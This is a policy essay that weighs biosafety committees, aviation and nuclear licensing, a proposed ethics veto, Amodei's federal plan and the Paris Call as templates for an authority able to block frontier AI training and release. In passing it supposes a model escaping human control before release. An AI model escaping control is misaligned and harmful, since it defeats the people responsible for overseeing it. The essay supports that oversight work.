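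About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger. The safest experiments needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed special containment rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. AI companies' safety frameworks similarly require more safeguards for more dangerous models.

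The rules from Asilomar got their force from outside the field, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that bound the institutions it funded. People often cite Asilomar as a success for self-regulation because scientists noticed a danger and held back before anyone got hurt. But nearly everyone there wanted the research to continue, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda.

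That summer, Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents, including a nun and a heating-oil dealer. The panel heard scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones. The council then made these recommendations law. The residents had to decide whether the scientists' answers were good enough for the people living next door. They didn't need to know how to splice a gene to do this, and they seem to have done it rather well.

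Under the current guidelines, an institution that receives NIH money for such work must have a biosafety committee of at least five people. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in its health and environment. An American research ethics board needs only one outside member, who doesn't have to represent any particular group.

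Many routine experiments are exempt from the guidelines. Others can start as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, but riskier ones need its approval first. A few, such as giving a germ resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it, also need approval from the NIH director.

The institution still appoints the committee, and a company without federal money may fall outside the guidelines. But NIH has adjusted the rules to the evidence, relaxing them repeatedly from the late 1970s as experience suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. An authority over AI could also start with strict rules and relax them later, if it collected the evidence to justify doing so.

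### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biosafety committees mostly judge whether a laboratory can contain an organism, not whether anyone should create it. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in October 2014, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with review by a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services.

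The panel considered only a handful of projects in its first years, because the agency that wanted to fund the research decided which proposals to send it. The panel also kept its members' names secret, so a researcher's neighbours could not find out who had judged the danger or challenge the judgment.

A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Scientists would first assess whether their own projects fell under it, a committee at their institution would check their assessment, and the most dangerous proposals would go to the government for review before they were funded. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the government had a new policy. The White House science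 office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and missed that deadline in September 2025.

At first, a general suspension took the place of case-by-case review. A suspension is quick, and it is hard to evade by wording a form cleverly. But it stops useful experiments along with reckless ones if both fit the definition, and researchers can't find out what they would have to change before they could proceed. The order also worked mainly through federal money, so its largest gap was privately funded research. That gap would matter even more in AI, where companies fund nearly all frontier work themselves.

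### Licences for aircraft and reactors

A manufacturer can't put a new airliner into passenger service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA sets the standard, and the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets it. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which under official guidance means about one chance in a billion per hour of flight.

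Regulators derived that figure from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. New aircraft should do no worse than that. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each may therefore happen only once in a billion hours:

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

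A precise limit didn't prevent two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react quickly if new flight-control software malfunctioned, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, partly because it lacked the staff to do it all, so Boeing was in effect making part of a decision that the law had taken away from it.

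The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has set a limit on acceptable risk. Since 1986 its goal has been that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. If that risk is about one in 2,000 a year, reactor accidents may add at most about one in two million. The commission uses the goal to shape its rules, and a company that wants to build a reactor has to show that it meets those rules.

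People who may be affected by a proposed reactor can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing before a licensing board. They must raise a specific dispute, and the NRC generally presumes that anyone living within 50 miles has enough at stake to take part. They can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court. Neighbours of an approved medical study have no comparable right to a hearing or appeal.

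Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. An AI authority would also need to be separate from any body that promotes AI.

Aviation's numerical limits would be harder to copy, because aviation had many millions of flight hours to learn from, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very wide range. It recommends setting limits with a margin of safety and after discussion among many interested groups. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on such limits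 too.

The burden of proof is easier to transfer to AI than the numbers are. A gap in the evidence counts against releasing a model if the company has to show that the model is safe enough, but in favour of release if an agency has to show that it is dangerous.

### Van de Poel's conditions for experiments on society

Martin and Schinzinger described all engineering as a social experiment. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, applies the idea only to technologies whose risks and benefits people have too little experience to know. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions for introducing them responsibly. Some concern harm: there must be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, the risks must be contained as far as reasonably possible, the technology must be scaled up gradually, and those introducing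 it must be able and willing to stop. Others concern fairness, such as extra protection for vulnerable people and a just distribution of hazards and benefits.

The conditions about consent differ most from those in medical research. A person who lives near a new kind of power station can't give or refuse consent the way a patient in a trial can, since the station will affect everyone nearby or nobody. Van de Poel instead asks that "democratically legitimized bodies" approve the experiment and that people know about it, can influence it, and can withdraw.

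Some of these conditions suit a frontier model well. A company can release the model to a few hundred testers before a few hundred million users, and keep the ability to switch it off. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would violate the condition about stopping, because nobody can recall copies from other people's computers. Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet, because people who don't use the model can still be harmed by it. A hospital, for example, can't opt out of being hacked by someone who uses it.

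The 16 conditions are a good list of questions for a reviewing body, but they don't establish one. Someone still has to decide which technologies count as experimental and what to do when a project meets only 13 of the conditions.

### A veto modelled partly on review boards

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose creating such an authority in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They are mainly worried about military uses of AI, and argue that ethics statements fail because the people who write them have no power to stop anything. Their proposal would give committees a protected veto over passing on or deploying research, triggered by a credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. It also includes an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation.

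An outside authority would give community members as much say as experts. For example, a funder could make grants conditional on a committee that includes at least two academics, one specialist in ethics or policy, and two representatives of communities the research might affect, and that keeps public records of its decisions. Universities could also write limits on use into their licences, and online repositories could restrict who may deploy a model. None of these measures needs a new law, so a university could start quickly.

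The paper takes several features from institutional review boards, including review before the work proceeds, binding decisions and mixed membership. Sahoo and colleagues recognise that these boards don't cover risks to outsiders or later uses of the findings, and they want their committees to cover both. They also write that review boards have "demonstrably constrained research harms", but this hasn't been shown, since nobody has compared the harm with and without review.

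Their model of why a veto matters has a similar weakness. Responsibility for a project passes along a chain of *n* organisations, and the share that anyone can enforce is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where α is the chance that each further organisation plays its part. With the default values, six organisations and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. Competition holds voluntary restraint at 15% of its maximum, so even the most thorough ethics review prevents only about 2% of the harm (0.13 × 0.15). With a veto, the enforceable share becomes 100% and the user of the model sets the level of restraint, so entering 80% prevents 80% of the harm. This calculation shows the effect of a perfect veto, but real vetoes can fail. The 1969 panel on the Tuskegee study would not have stopped the study even if it had held one.

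The proposal is also unclear about publication. Sahoo and colleagues say the veto should apply to transfer and deployment, not to enquiry or publication, but the committee in their example reviews research "before publication". The inconsistency matters because publishing a model's weights also transfers the model. A company that pays for its own research and uses its own model wouldn't need the university, the funder or the repository.

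Deciding which communities get a veto is harder. People whom a government tracks with face recognition have a strong claim to a say over the software. But the software also affects the criminals it catches, and they should not have a veto, just as the managers of an abusive care home should not have one over a study of the home.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to create a public authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing frontier AI development in general.

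Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main details of a proposal. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether safeguards work as the company describes. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

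Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, compares the evaluators to the examiners who work on site at large banks, and calls the power to block training "something close to a license to train". This power is the most important part of the plan, because a model can escape or fall into the wrong hands before its release, and a review at the point of sale would come too late to prevent that.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, during which a much stronger model could not help build its successors. The delay is intended, unlike in ethics review, where it is an unwanted side effect. Lifland estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would prefer a longer wait.

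The plan doesn't define "unacceptable" risk. Companies' frameworks don't either, but under this plan a public agency would decide. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because so little is known about how to measure these risks, but still prefers giving an agency this power to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

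On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to Parekh, the essay includes no role for government and no means of enforcement.

| | Biosafety committee | Nuclear licensing | Veto proposal | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Types of genetic experiment | Building or running a reactor | Credible risk of military use, surveillance or illegality | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model |
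| Who decides | Local experts and at least two community members | Federal commission | Experts and affected communities | Government, helped by licensed testers |
| What they see | The researcher's plan | The company's safety analysis, inspections | Disclosures and reports on use | Risk assessments, tests, evaluators' findings |
| Can they refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for transfer and deployment | Yes, including training |
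| Who hears appeals | Left to the institution | The commission, then the courts | An appeal procedure | A defined administrative process |

Congress may not pass anything like this soon. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats, whose leaders favour a bill, take control of both houses in January. The president would still have to sign it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

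### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments include France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not listed as signatories.

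The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signers promised to share information about serious incidents.

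None of this gives an outside body the right to refuse a model. The developers promised to be able to shut a model down, but each decides when to do so. The declaration also sets no deadline, penalty or common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks adequate means of enforcement.

One sentence commits the signers to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This requires very little in countries that have no such standards, but the commitment could become stronger over time. If Britain or Canada adopted standards, a signer that ignored them would break its commitment as well as the law.

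### Expertise, secrecy and delay

An authority needs reviewers who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies or could earn far more there. A short-staffed regulator may hand the work back to the company, as the FAA did with Boeing on the 737 MAX. A single national body would at least need fewer experts than a separate board for every company. Finding a fault in a safety argument also takes fewer people than building the model, especially if the company has to repair the argument itself. For example, a small METR team learned a good deal about Anthropic in 11 weeks.

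The evidence those reviewers need is often secret, sometimes for good reasons. A report explaining exactly how a model could help make a weapon, for example, shouldn't be public. Nuclear regulators read confidential material themselves and keep it out of the public record. Reviewers can still be named when their evidence is secret, though the panel on dangerous pathogens kept its members' names secret too. An AI authority could publish its members' names, its decision and as many of its reasons as possible, and let a second group with security clearance check the rest.

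Software changes too often for every update to wait for approval, and hospitals might wait months for a tool that finds security flaws in their systems. Biosafety rules avoid much of this delay by exempting routine experiments. An AI law could similarly require approval for new frontier models and large increases in ability, but allow security fixes to be released immediately. It could also set deadlines, as a May 2025 executive order did when it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. But a missed deadline should never count as approval, because a company could then get approved by submitting more documents than the agency can read in time.

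### Capture by incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules they can afford and newcomers can't. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, which is plausible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and a rule that made everybody wait could help preserve that lead.

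Some features of the plan count against this reading. The plan applies to frontier models, which cost so much to train that few newcomers could build one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for the opposite on both points.

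The more serious danger of capture comes from who sits on the authority and who pays the testers. Companies that chose their own licensed testers would create the same conflict of interest as sponsors who choose commercial review boards, so the agency should assign the testers. It could also bar departing staff from working for the companies for a few years. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, sensibly supports regulation without leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

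According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks also argues that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. This is true, and Anthropic recently delayed a training run without such permission. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the public still faces the risk from them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, cites this competitive pressure as a reason for government help. Self-restraint by companies also gives no say to people who want to help decide how much restraint there is.

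### Political misuse and developers abroad

A government that can block a training run can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this fear realistic. A president might delay a model whose answers offend him, or approve one whose owner donated to his campaign.

The usual protections are written criteria, published reasons, appeal to a court, and regulators with fixed terms. They help but can fail, as when President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, well before his term was due to end. A narrow power is therefore safer than a broad one. A law could let the authority refuse a model because it helps people make biological weapons or escapes human control, and forbid the authority from considering political views in the model's output. A company appealing a refusal would then have something definite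 to prove in court.

One objection to an American authority is that it would slow American companies but not developers abroad. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while restricting chip exports. In Mowshowitz's summary, the reply to the objection is that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that precautions are worthwhile, but thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

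Both can be right, because the objection is weak against a short delay, such as a 60-day review, but strong against a long one, such as a ten-year halt by one country.

International oversight has mixed precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report that a country broke its commitments, but penalties are up to the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. Aviation is a more encouraging example. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and Europe followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it on 13 March. National authorities that can each refuse a product may catch one another's mistakes, although this works for an AI model only if someone can still withdraw it.

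### Review without a list of subjects

Much of what an institutional review board does could transfer to AI. Reviewers could see a written plan before the work starts, refuse it or ask for changes, and keep checking once the work is under way. Reviewers could also make the company reduce the risk before they weigh what remains. If a model is very good at finding security flaws, for example, the company might give it to hospitals and software makers for three months before selling it to everyone else.

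Local review boards would work badly for AI development. A university board can refuse a study at its own hospital, but if every AI company had its own board, the most permissive one would set the risk for everybody. The rule that boards should ignore the long-range effects of new knowledge would also have to be dropped, because much of the danger comes from how other people use a model.

The largest loss is the consent of the people put at risk. If a new model raised the yearly chance of a crippling cyberattack on each of 6,000 hospitals by one in 1,000, there would be about six more attacks a year. Even with a list of the hospitals, nobody could know in advance which patients would be in them during an attack, and many of those patients would be healthy now and have no reason to pay attention. Even the NRC's approach to neighbours would fail, because the NRC can draw a 50-mile circle around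 a reactor, but a model that helps hackers endangers a hospital in Nairobi as much as one in San Francisco.

Public hearings, elected legislatures and panels of residents like the one in Cambridge could represent some of these people. But their permission would be much weaker than a patient's signed consent, and none of them would represent the patients in Nairobi unless other governments took part.

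American research rules limit risk more strictly for children, who can't consent, than for adults, who can. People who can't refuse an AI company's risks are more like the children in this respect. This is a reason for an AI authority to cap the risk to outsiders, and not only compare total benefit with total harm. The NRC's goal of one in two million works roughly this way, since cheaper electricity doesn't justify more danger to a reactor's neighbours.
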